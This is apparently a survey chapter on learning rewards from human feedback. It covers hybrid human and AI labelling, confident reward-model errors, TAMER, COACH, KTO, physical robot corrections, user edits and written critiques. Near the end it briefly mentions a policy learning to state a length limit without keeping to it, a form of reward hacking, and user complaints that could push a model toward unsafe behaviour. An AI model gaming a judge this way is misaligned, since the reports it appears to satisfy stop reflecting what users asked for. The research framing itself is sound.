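The work can also be divided by how the labels are expected to affect the reward model. *Hybrid Preferences*, by Miranda and colleagues, studies which comparisons should get human labels and which should get a model's. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), the method predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on different mixtures of human and AI labels, and uses the predictions to choose a mixture. In principle, it could send people a pair on which the AI labeller is confident, if human labels on such pairs tend to improve the reward model. The experiments in *Hybrid Preferences* covered reward models and choosing the best of several responses, but not training a policy. *Who Should We Listen to More?* does train a policy, using DPO on a mixture of human labels and AI probabilities, and judges the division by how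 well it serves users with different preferences.

Routing can also have more than two destinations. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system for labelling e-commerce data according to fixed rules. A language model answers directly when that is probably enough and reasons at length when that is likely to help. People label the cases where both kinds of answer look unreliable.

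### Looking for labels that are probably wrong

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, let a model label everything first and then searched for its mistakes. GPT-4o labelled all the pairs, and a reward model trained on those labels. For each pair, they then calculated

gap = r(the response GPT-4o preferred) − r(the response GPT-4o rejected)

The reward model mostly learns patterns that many of the labels share. A label that contradicts these patterns gets a small or negative gap, even though the model trained on it. If GPT-4o preferred A, but the reward model gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 3, the gap is −2 and the label is probably wrong. The method automatically reverses the labels with the most negative gaps, and people check those with the next-lowest gaps. The method then trains a new reward model on the human answers, each counted four times, and on the model labels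 with larger gaps, leaving out many doubtful pairs in between. After several rounds, the last reward model relabels the whole dataset.

The next table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred a policy trained with DPO on each set of labels over the version before preference training.

| Source of the labels | Human share | Dialogue (HH-RLHF) | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 49.2% | 59.2% |
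| GPT-4o, with random pairs labelled by people | 6–7% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 6–7% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People | 100% | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The human answers were essential. In an ablation on the dialogue data, five rounds without them raised the reward model's accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.7%, while the full method reached 87.7%. But adding human answers without the extra weight and the filtering raised accuracy to only 75.8%, so a few corrections have little effect when the errors around them stay in the data.

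Xu and colleagues altered some of the human labels in these experiments. They first trained a reward model on all the original labels, then reversed those that contradicted its predictions, 25% for dialogue and 20% for summaries. They treated the altered labels as the truth and used them for the "human" answers. This had some justification, since DPO did better on the altered labels than on the originals (55.7% against 51.0% for dialogue). However, it also makes the answers easier for a reward model to predict, which favours a method that relies on a reward model to find mistakes. With real annotators, 6 or 7% might not be enough.

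### Human labels as a guide for 26 million others

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the largest project of this kind, started from 40 million preference pairs in public datasets, nearly all with text written by language models, and processed them in two stages.

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. The team tested the current reward model on a set of "gold" labels that people had checked. For each gold pair that the reward model got wrong, the system retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. If the model gave the right answer a probability p above one half, the system retrieved 8(1 − p) pairs, rounded up, so a confident correct answer led to only one. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs by vote, with similar gold pairs in their prompts as examples. Because the search starts from failures on human labels, it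 can find areas where the reward model is confidently wrong, if the gold set contains an example.

The second stage used no people. Two reward models, one from the first stage and one trained only on gold labels, checked the existing labels of the remaining pairs. Language models relabelled the pairs where the first-stage reward model disagreed with the label.

People fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, less than 2% of the 26 million in the final training set. The true share may be lower, because the paper reports 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week over about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. Each annotation took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost 10 to 70 cents. The annotators could use search engines and language models but had to make the final judgement themselves. With these tools and detailed guidelines, their labels improved a reward model's average benchmark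 score by 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 when they saw only the conversation and the two responses.

The final 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. In a test on an early version of the data, eight rounds of filtering with human guidance raised the average from 71.0 to 79.0. Filtering with only language models and a reward model reached 74.2.

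### Confident errors that trigger no question

The main objection to routing questions by confidence is that a model can be confident but consistently wrong. If the members of an ensemble share a mistake, as they can with unfamiliar robot clips, they agree with each other and the question is never sent to a person. In *AERO*, the policy would also train on the wrong label.

Confident errors were common. In a separate run, the *AERO* team also sent the labeller 6,381 pairs that the ensemble had labelled itself, and used the answers only for evaluation. The labeller agreed with the ensemble on 76.4% of them, so nearly a quarter of the ensemble's labels were wrong by the labeller's standard, even though the heads had largely agreed on those prompts and the algorithm had picked the most confident pair for each.

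The labeller is also a doubtful substitute for people. Liu and colleagues tested the same reward model as a filter for public preference data, keeping labels that matched its predictions and reversing the others. They then asked people to judge a random sample of the results.

| Filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (AERO's labeller) | 69% | 57% |
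| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 61% |
| Both of these | 71% | 60% |
| Reward model trained only on gold labels | 84% | 88% |
| Gold model and first-stage model together | 86% | 92% |

Combining the two older models did not help, as one would expect if they make many of the same mistakes. Training on human-checked labels helped a great deal. People still rejected 14% of the labels that the best filter kept, and the automatic second stage would not have sent those labels to a person.

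Style causes some of the shared errors. The hardest pairs in RM-Bench, a test for reward models, contain a correct answer and an incorrect one with a more attractive style. Guessing would score 50%, but four of the nine earlier reward models in Liu and colleagues' comparison scored lower, the lowest at 42.1%. An ensemble of such models would often agree on the wrong answer. The team's own 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.5%.

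A simple remedy is to also send people a random sample of the confident cases. *RLTHF* includes a small check of this kind at the start, in which people label fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, all from the region where the reward model agrees most strongly with GPT-4o. Random checks work much better for common errors than for rare ones. If 5% of confident labels are wrong, 60 checks have a 95% chance of including at least one error, but a type of error that affects one label in a thousand would take about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

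Calibration uses such checks to set the threshold. A model is calibrated if, for example, nine in ten of the answers it gives a 90% probability are right. *HyPAC* (2026) divides annotation between language models and experts with a guaranteed limit on the error rate, though for tasks other than preference labelling. Even with a limit on the overall rate, errors can be concentrated in one subject. If the limit is 5% and medical questions make up 3% of the prompts, the model could get all of them wrong. In online training the policy's responses also keep changing, so a threshold that was right in one round may be too low a few rounds later.

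Finally, a test set labelled by people can reveal errors that the training labels and the automatic benchmarks share. Liu and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter reward model beat GPT-4o by 75.2 to 70.4 on the seven benchmarks, most of which have automatically generated labels. But on a separate set of human judgements, GPT-4o agreed with people 74.3% of the time and the small model 71.0%. The 8-billion-parameter model did best on both, agreeing with people 81.2% of the time.

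## Ratings, evaluative critiques and corrections

A comparison shows which of two behaviours a person prefers, but not by how much, or what would have been better than both. People can also rate a single behaviour, rank several, point out what is wrong with one, or correct it. Each kind of feedback needs its own rule for turning it into a training signal.

### How much one answer can carry

Researchers measure an answer's information in bits. One bit is the information in a fair coin toss, or 0.693 nats. An answer picked from k possibilities carries at most log₂ k bits.

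| Answer | Possibilities | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison, or "good" against "bad" | 2 | 1 bit |
| Best of four responses | 4 | 2 bits |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 7 | 2.8 bits |
| Full ranking of four responses | 24 | 4.6 bits |
| Replacing one word in a 100-word reply with one of 10,000 others | 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits |

A ranking of four responses determines all six pairwise comparisons, but it carries 4.6 bits of information instead of 6 because some comparisons follow from others. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C.

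Real answers carry less information than these limits, partly because many are predictable. If a user approves of 95% of replies, each verdict provides at most 0.29 bits on average. Errors reduce the information further. Suppose the learner knows that two clips differ in reward by 1 but has no idea which is better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the person picks the better clip 73% of the time, so the answer carries 0.16 bits. If the rewards differ by 2, it carries 0.47 bits.

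Some of the information may also be of little use, because most of the 20 bits in a replaced word concern that one sentence rather than the user's general taste.

### Every answer as a choice

Jeon and colleagues describe all these kinds of feedback with one model, which they call *reward-rational implicit choice*. A person picks an option c from a set of options, and the chance of each option is

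P(c) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over the whole set. A reward scores behaviour, not a push or a button press, so the *grounding function* ψ translates each option into the behaviour it stands for. As before, the rationality factor β measures how consistently the person chooses.

In a comparison, the set contains two behaviours, and each stands for itself. If two routes have rewards of 3 and 2, the person picks the better one with probability 0.73 when β is 1 and 0.95 when β is 3. As β grows without limit, the choice becomes a firm constraint that no other behaviour in the set has a higher reward.

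A person making a correction chooses from a larger set of options, which they are not shown. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug too high above a table. The person can leave the arm alone or push it down by 20 cm or 40 cm. The grounding function bends the planned path smoothly through the new point and keeps both ends fixed. The table lists the probability of each option, with β = 1, under two assumptions about what the person wants.

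| Option | Reward if lower is always better | Chance | Reward if 20 cm lower is best | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the arm alone | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Push down 20 cm | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Push down 40 cm | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.21 |

If the person pushes the arm down by 20 cm, the odds shift by a factor of 2.4 towards the second account, because the person could have pushed further and didn't. Many methods would record only that the new path is better than the old one. That comparison has a probability of 0.73 under both accounts, so it can't help to decide between them.

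This reasoning can fail because the learner has to guess which options the person had. If the person couldn't reach any lower, stopping at 20 cm doesn't show that 20 cm is the ideal height. A post on the forum LessWrong, *introduction to choice set misspecification in reward*, describes this as a mismatch between the options a person considered and those the robot assumes.

### "Good" as a label: TAMER

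The simplest way to give an evaluative critique is to press one key for "good" or another for "bad". *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, which treats each key press as a label for what the agent has just done. TAMER fits a function H(s, a) that predicts the person's feedback for action a in state s, then takes the action with the highest prediction. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, it doesn't add up future feedback, because the trainer is assumed to have considered the consequences already. When nobody presses a key, TAMER leaves the model unchanged, since the trainer may have stopped watching.

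People also take time to react. In the car-in-a-valley task, the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds, so a key press arrives after the action that prompted it. Knox and Stone spread the credit evenly from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before the press. The actions that began 0.60 and 0.45 seconds before the press each get 37.5% of the credit, and the one that began 0.30 seconds before gets 25%.

Nine people trained agents to play Tetris. By the third game, these agents cleared an average of 66 lines, while the four other learning methods in the paper's table cleared five or fewer. Two of those methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Another 19 people trained the car. Their agents beat a standard reinforcement learning algorithm tuned for quick learning, but they outperformed a version tuned over 20 episodes only in the first five. At least a quarter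 of the trainers in each task could not program. This kind of feedback seems most useful for getting a decent policy quickly.

### "Good" as an improvement: COACH

TAMER's labels are consistent only if the trainer judges an action the same way regardless of how the agent usually behaves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this with a virtual dog that had to reach a goal without crossing forbidden squares. Participants watched the dog take either a bad, an acceptable or a good route twice. On the third attempt, the dog always took the acceptable route, and participants rated each step from −50 to 50.

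| Earlier behaviour | Average rating of the first step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Acceptable | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

Participants praised a step when it was an improvement and criticised the same step when it was not. They had also heard in advance how well trained their dog was, which may have strengthened the effect.

MacGlashan and colleagues therefore proposed COACH, which treats feedback as an estimate of the *advantage*:

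A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the expected return from taking action a and then following the current policy, and V is the expected return from following that policy from the start. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 1, 2 and 3. While the agent nearly always takes the worst, the middle action has an advantage of about +1. Once the agent usually takes the best, the middle action's advantage is about −1. TAMER would treat these two verdicts as contradictory labels for one action. COACH multiplies the feedback f by the direction in which the action becomes more probable:

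change in parameters = α f ∇ log π(a|s)

Here α is the step size. Both verdicts then move the policy the right way, and COACH needs no separate model of the feedback.

The difference showed up on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that combined simpler skills. TAMER could also unlearn a behaviour in response to praise. The trainer first gave many rapid rewards for staying still when a ball was in view, which added up to a high score. A later single reward for staying still lowered its predicted score below the score for moving forward, so the robot drove forward.

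One of the paper's authors did all the training, though, and knew how COACH would use the feedback. The proof that COACH converges also assumes that feedback matches the advantage on average, or differs from it only by an amount that doesn't depend on the action. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves a similar result for a version that spreads feedback over earlier actions. Real trainers can't see the policy and have to estimate it from what the agent does, and they may press only "good" or "bad". The version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) uses feedback of −1, 0 or 1, which gives the direction of the change but not how much better the action was. It allows just over a second for the trainer to react, compared with 0.2 seconds on the TurtleBot, so the delay has to suit the task.

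The two methods are less opposed than they look, because Knox and Stone already suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, and recommended a model that could adapt to such changes. Jeon and colleagues offer a third interpretation, in which "bad" means that the person would have preferred the behaviour they expected, so the learner has to guess what that behaviour was.

### Thumbs up and thumbs down

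Chatbot users give much the same kind of feedback when they click a thumb. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that Ethayarajh and colleagues published in 2024, trains a language model on such verdicts without needing pairs. It starts from the implicit reward in DPO and computes

v = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) − z)))

where β again sets how closely the policy stays to the reference model ρ, and z is a reference point that reflects how far the policy has moved from that model on average. Training raises v for replies that users liked and lowers it for those they disliked. The slope of v is steepest when the implicit reward is close to z. If the model strongly contradicts a label, KTO therefore changes little, which limits the damage from a mistaken click but also makes some hard examples difficult to learn. DPO gives such examples the most weight.

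Judgements of single replies depend on the user's standards. A user may approve of a rough answer to a hard question and reject a better answer to an easy one. A comparison avoids this problem because both replies answer the same prompt, but it can't show that both are bad. Numerical ratings can record degrees of quality, but one person's 5 may be another's 3. In the dog experiment, even the boundary between praise and criticism changed with the trainer's expectations.

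### Rankings and best-of-N choices

Ranking four responses amounts to choosing the best of the four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. Under the reward-rational model, the probability of the ranking is the product of the probabilities of those three choices. The InstructGPT team used a simpler method, splitting each ranking into all its pairs. Its labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs from the same ranking are not independent, and shuffling all the pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit. The team therefore kept all the pairs from a prompt in the same training batch.

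Labelling takes less work if the person only picks the best of N responses. Developers usually pair the winner with one of the losers, chosen at random or because it was the worst. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a Bradley-Terry reward model learns from such pairs. The cleanest case pairs the winner with a separate random response. Let F be the share of the language model's responses that are no better than a given one. If each single response is rare, the learned reward is approximately

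log N + (N − 1) log F

A response at the 90th percentile then scores 0.59 more than one at the median if N is 2, and 4.1 more if N is 8. The ranking is correct, but the gap between two responses' scores depends on N and on how many responses lie between them, not on how much better people think one is.

If the loser comes from the same N responses, this formula no longer holds exactly. The better response in any pair always wins, so an unrestricted reward model could keep widening the gap between their scores without limit. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, for reward models with bounded scores, the result approaches the one the formula gives as N grows.

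A larger N makes each comparison more decisive, but the winners all come from the top of the range, so the data contain few comparisons among middling responses. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small one when generating responses is the main constraint. To separate two responses that matter in use, they suggest adjusting the source so that more responses fall between them. The theory assumes that the judge always finds the best response and that there are no ties, but people reading sixteen long answers would probably make mistakes.

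### Marking the part that matters

Comparisons and ratings do not identify which part of the behaviour led to the judgement. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu and colleagues asked people to mark faults in long answers and label each one as irrelevant or repetitive text, a factual error or missing information. They trained a separate reward model to detect each type of fault. During reinforcement learning, these models gave rewards for individual sentences or shorter spans as well as for the whole answer.

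Jeon and colleagues suggest a version for robots in which the person picks the best stretch of a run. A 50-step run has 41 possible 10-step stretches, so the answer carries at most 5.4 bits of information. The same formula gives the probability of each choice.

A marked span shows where a fault became visible, which isn't always where it began. A Hopper that lands badly may have jumped too early, but a viewer might mark only the landing. Unmarked text is also ambiguous, because the person may have approved of it or not read it.

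### Pushing a robot arm

Many robot arms treat a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way and then returns to its planned path, so somebody who wants a mug carried lower has to keep pushing until the task ends. In 2017, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, used the push as evidence about the reward instead. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as closeness to the table, and each push leads to four steps:

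1. Bend the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, and treat the result as the path the person intended.
2. Add up each feature along both paths.
3. Update each weight: new weight = old weight + α × (total along the intended path − total along the planned path).
4. Plan the movement again with the new weights.

If closeness to the table totals 4 along the planned path and 7 along the path the person intended, and the learning rate α is 0.1, the weight on closeness rises by 0.3. The arm can then stay low after the person lets go.

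Ten people with technical backgrounds tried this on a real arm. They had to keep a cup upright, carry it lower, and keep it away from a laptop. With the learning arm, they used less force, spent less time pushing and got movements closer to the target than with an arm that always returned to its plan. They rated the learning arm 5.1 out of 7 for understanding what they wanted, against 1.7 for the other arm, but found it no more predictable. Bajcsy and colleagues had chosen the target movements and shown them to participants, and the robot already knew which two features mattered. The study therefore tested whether people could convey a given goal, not whether the robot could discover the participants' own preferences.

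Shivaswamy and Joachims had studied essentially the same update in *coactive learning*, where a user returns a version that is somewhat better than the system's proposal but not necessarily the best possible. For example, if the proposal is worth 4 to the user and the best option is worth 10, a correction worth 7 closes half the gap. They proved that if corrections close at least a fixed fraction of the gap, the average gap falls as 1/√T over T rounds. The update changes the weights in proportion to the difference between the two versions, so it uses more information than which one is better.

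That makes accidental changes harmful. Someone who pulls a cup down towards the table may also pull it towards their own body, and the robot then learns to come closer to people. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) proposes changing only the weight of the feature that the push altered most. In simulations with a user who made this mistake, the user had to correct the robot during an average of 3.56 time steps, compared with 5.24 when every weight changed. The two rules did equally well with a user who pushed perfectly. The one-weight rule can still pick the wrong feature, and a person who wants to change two features has to correct them at different times.

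Both rules treat each push as a separate event. According to *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021), this loses information because successive corrections are connected. For example, somebody might push the robot up to lift a cup over a laptop, then push it down on the other side. The first push by itself looks like a preference for carrying cups high, but the two together suggest only that the robot should avoid the laptop.

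A recorded correction may also be partly the robot's own work. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) models a user who only nudges the robot:

recorded action = (1 − α) × robot's action + α × user's preferred action

where α is now the strength of the correction. If the robot is turning by 10 degrees, the user wants 30 and α is 0.3, the record shows 16 degrees. A policy that imitates the record would aim for 16. Because the robot's action reflects what earlier users taught it, the record of one person's correction also contains traces of theirs.

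### When people take over, and when they stop the robot

The timing of an intervention is informative, as is what the person does next. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. The usual method turns each correction into one preference for the corrected path over the rest of the planned path. Wang and Fitzgerald compared this method with one that matched 30 points on the two paths, and with two that used only the behaviour before the intervention. They used each method to train a value function, which scores how good a moment in the movement is.

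The table shows how well these functions inferred the person's goal and how closely they predicted the time until the person intervened. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

| Preferences used | Error in the goal (KL divergence) | Error in the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected path beats planned path as a whole | 0.703 | 1.12 seconds |
| Corrected path beats planned path at 30 matched points | 0.073 | 1.18 seconds |
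| Each moment beats the next until the person intervenes | 0.159 | 0.94 seconds |
| Value rises to a peak, then falls until the person intervenes | 0.239 | 1.11 seconds |

The single "new beats old" preference did worst at finding the goal, and its results varied widely between runs. Much of its error came from averaging over the whole path, since matching points along the path reduced the error by about 90%. The moments before the intervention also gave a good estimate of the goal, although they contain none of the correction. A model that combined matched points with steadily falling value did about as well as the better of its two parts on each test. It also worked for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

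The timing test favours models trained on timing, and Wang and Fitzgerald did not use the learned values to train a robot. The assumption that every moment is worse than the last must often be wrong, because a robot can move well for several seconds before it makes a sudden mistake.

Corrections are not always improvements. In the *Q-OIL* (2026) experiments, eight people with experience of remote control supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and tended to step in when its progress stalled. The human's action scored higher than the robot's on a reference measure of long-term value in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. If the errors are symmetrical, a "new beats old" label carries at most 0.12 bits of information when it is right 69.9% of the time, and about 0.001 bits when it is right 51.8% of the time. The paper concludes that corrections should guide the policy only loosely. *ROVE*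 (2026) also treats interventions on humanoid robots as mixed in quality, because these robots are hard to control remotely.

One way to get cleaner pairs is to let people intervene before the robot makes a mistake. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the person sees a preview of the planned motion overlaid on the real workspace and can take over before the robot carries it out. The system then pairs the unused plan with the person's action from the same position and over the same length of time. Like two replies to one prompt, the two options share a starting point and differ only in the action.

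Stopping a robot conveys less detail. Jeon and colleagues model the off switch as a choice between letting the robot finish its plan and having it stay where it is. If staying still has a reward of 0 and the plan a reward of −3, the person presses the switch with probability 0.95 when β is 1. The robot learns that its plan was worse than doing nothing, but not what it should have done. If somebody stops it for an unrelated reason, such as dinner being ready, it may wrongly infer that the plan was bad. Not pressing the switch is evidence for the plan only if the person was watching.

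### Edits to a language model's text

People who use a language model to write often change the draft before they send it. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, describe three ways to learn from this:

- Supervised training uses the edited text as the right answer, which assumes that the user fixed nearly everything.
- Preference training uses the pair "edited text beats draft", for example with DPO, and assumes only that the edit was an improvement.
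- Cost-based training treats the size of the edit as a penalty and learns to predict it, which assumes that larger edits mean worse drafts.

A preference pair made from an edit does not record how much the user changed. Changing two words in a 100-word email and rewriting eighty both count as one win for the edited text. If the user changes nothing, the two texts are identical, so the DPO margin is always 0 and the model learns nothing from a draft that the user may have thought perfect. Supervised training can use that draft as a good example, and the cost-based method records a cost of zero.

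Misra and colleagues tested the first two methods on tasks from PRELUDE, a 2024 project by Ge Gao and colleagues that inferred a written description of a user's taste from past edits. In these tasks, a language model simulates a user whose hidden preferences, such as a structured email with a professional greeting, depend on where the source article came from. The writing model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, was trained on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails. "Full" edits met all the hidden preferences and "partial" edits met only some. The table shows how much editing the trained model's drafts needed on 200 new tasks, as a share of the draft's length, when the user made full edits.

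| Training | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Supervised and DPO losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing between the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Supervised training barely improved summaries when the edits were partial, because it taught the model to stop where the user had stopped. This agrees with the paper's theory that the error from supervised training grows as edits fall further short of the ideal text. But DPO on full edits made summaries worse than no training. The DPO-trained models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the team had to cut off the repetitions.

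Combining the supervised and DPO losses produced by far the best summaries. The supervised loss directly raises the probability of the edited text, whereas DPO alone can lower it as long as the draft's probability falls further. The combination helped little on emails with partial edits. The last method in the table starts with all the trained models and gradually shifts towards those whose drafts need the least editing. It was never the best method, but its largest shortfall across the four settings was smaller than any other method's, though only slightly smaller than that of the combined loss.

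Misra and colleagues did not test the cost-based method, which was hard to implement. Instead of human editors, they used a simulated user that edits every draft to fit its preferences. A real user may leave a flawed draft unedited because it is good enough, or because they have given up on it and written the email themselves.

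## Feedback in natural language

A person who watches Hopper fall over can give an evaluative critique by pressing a key for "bad", or a written critique such as "it jumped before it had finished crouching". This written critique gives the reason for the judgement and implies what to change. Written critiques can also state general rules, such as "never land that hard", which apply to clips the person hasn't seen.

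The Bradley-Terry model turns a comparison into a training signal, but no such formula exists for feedback in natural language. A program or another model has to interpret the feedback first, and may misinterpret it. Researchers have used this kind of feedback to infer a reward, to produce better outputs for training, to check a judging model's reasons, and to rewrite a reward program.

### Inferring a reward from the wording

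In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) had 104 pairs of people play a game. One player steered a robot that collected coloured shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points. The other player could see the values and sent chat messages after each round. In 63% of rounds the messages included praise or criticism, such as "Keep it up excellent". In 34% they described the objects ("I think Yellow is bad"), and in 6% they named a better move ("Top left would have been better").

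The learning program gives each message a sentiment score s and works out which objects it is about. It then looks for values w that satisfy

s ≈ Σ fᵢ wᵢ

where fᵢ is the share of the message that concerns objects of kind i. Suppose the robot has collected three blue squares and a pink circle, and the teacher writes "good job", with a score of 8. The program learns only that 0.75w(blue square) + 0.25w(pink circle) is about 8, which many pairs of values satisfy. "Blue squares are good", with the same score, gives the value of blue squares directly.

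In live games with new teachers, this program earned 35% of the highest possible score, averaged over ten rounds. Human learners earned 44%, although they could also see their own scores. A second version reached 43% by treating a bare mention such as "pink circles" as praise and lowering its estimate for every kind of object the teacher left out. A neural network trained on earlier messages earned 35% and misread negative descriptions, which were rare in its data.

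The game had only nine kinds of object, so a short list of synonyms was enough to work out what a message was about, but nobody could write such a list for comments on essays.

### Training on the revision

A large language model can read the comment itself and rewrite the output. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, used this to train GPT-3 to summarise Reddit posts:

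1. A language model writes a summary.
2. A person comments on its most important shortcoming.
3. The model writes five revisions based on the comment.
4. The model scores how well each revision follows the comment, and GPT-3 trains on the best one.

The person only has to describe the improvement, whereas a correction requires them to make it.

At the time, this took a very large model. When the team asked GPT-3 to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter version got it exactly right 38.5% of the time, while the 6.7-billion-parameter version did so only 8.2% of the time. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), an earlier report on the method, also found that only the largest models could use comments effectively.

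After training on 5,000 revisions, GPT-3 wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 31.3% of the time. Training on 5,000 summaries written by the annotators gave 28.9%. Both did worse than generating 64 summaries and picking one with a reward model fitted to comparisons. Combining that selection with training on revisions raised the figure to 50.8%, so the comments and the comparisons seem to have provided different information.

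The comments may have contributed less than these results suggest. People preferred a revision to the original 63.9% of the time when the model had received a comment and 59.4% when it had not, a gap only about twice the standard error of either figure. The comments had a clearer effect on content. Revisions addressed the annotator's main point 49.6% of the time with the comment and 30.8% without it. Choosing the best of five revisions raised the rate with comments to 57.4%, but the model still misread or ignored many comments.

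### Better first answers

Most users want a good answer straight away, without having to comment on a draft. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts, with a comment in between. This improved the second answer but gave little extra benefit to the first, so they tried two remedies.

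*Self-distillation* trains the model to give the revised answer in reply to the original question alone. Each revision has the weight

reward of the revision − average reward of the first attempts

If a fifth of the first attempts succeed and every revision succeeds, the weight is 0.8. Subtracting the average reward of the revisions, which is more usual, would give a weight of 0, so the model would learn nothing from a comment that always works. Training only on successful revisions, much as Scheurer and colleagues had done, also gave worse results.

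*Feedback modelling* trains the model to predict the comment on its own answer, alongside the usual reward. The table shows the quality of first answers from a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Task | Before training | Reward only | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (share correct) | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Maths, MATH500 (share correct) | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
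| Stories (score out of 10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

Self-distillation worked less well when the comments included only whether the answer was correct, so their content mattered. However, a model with 235 billion parameters wrote the comments, so part of the gain may come from the larger model's knowledge, and people's comments might not help as much.

Real users' comments are already plentiful, because people often reply to a chatbot with a complaint or a request for changes. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained on these replies with a form of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, the method that the Apertus 1.5 developers used with their charter. For each word of its earlier answer, the model calculates

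log P(word, given the conversation and the user's next message) − log P(word, given the conversation)

and training makes words with a positive result more likely and words with a negative one less likely. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of an unwanted word from 0.5 to 0.05, the result for that word is −2.3. If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities hardly move and the model learns little.

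Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on 14,000 real conversations that earlier researchers had selected for signs of feedback. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters improved from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 13.7 to 16.2 in creative writing. A smaller model gained more on AlpacaEval 2, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on difficult maths and coding prompts. When trained on randomly selected conversations, the larger model gained less on AlpacaEval 2 and got slightly worse at maths and coding. The team warns that the method can't distinguish a fair complaint from an attempt to push the model towards unsafe behaviour.

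All these methods depend on how well the model understands feedback. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) reports that language models often struggle to learn from corrections in conversation, and trains them to do so in simulated lessons. Practice on maths problems also helped models use feedback on code. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that self-distillation stalls because the model's answers improve but its ability to interpret feedback is not trained. Training that ability as well gave better results in science and coding than earlier self-distillation methods or training with automatic checks alone, but the approach showed limits on strict maths problems and with models that started out weak.

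### How a judge can be right for the wrong reasons

Written critiques can also improve a reward model. A *generative reward model* is a language model that compares two responses in writing and then picks the better one. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if its choice matches the human label and 0 otherwise. This reward does not depend on the content of the written comparison.

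*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wants adverts for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. A human expert preferred response B because response A was too long, left out the product's name and used hashtags. The expert also noted that B didn't mention playing in advance, which the user had asked for. OpenAI's o3-mini chose B too, but it praised the emoji, the clear labels and a heading that read "Under 100 Characters", and made none of the expert's four points. The stronger o3 checked the lengths and made three of the four. A policy trained against o3-mini might learn to state a limit without keeping to it.

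A judge can often reach the correct verdict by luck because there are only two to choose from. Suppose it finds the real reason for 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest. It will guess correctly on about half of the remaining 40%, so it will be right on about 80% of all pairs, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be guesses. If it instead solved 60% of a set of maths problems and guessed among a thousand possible answers on the rest, fewer than one in a thousand of its correct answers would be guesses.

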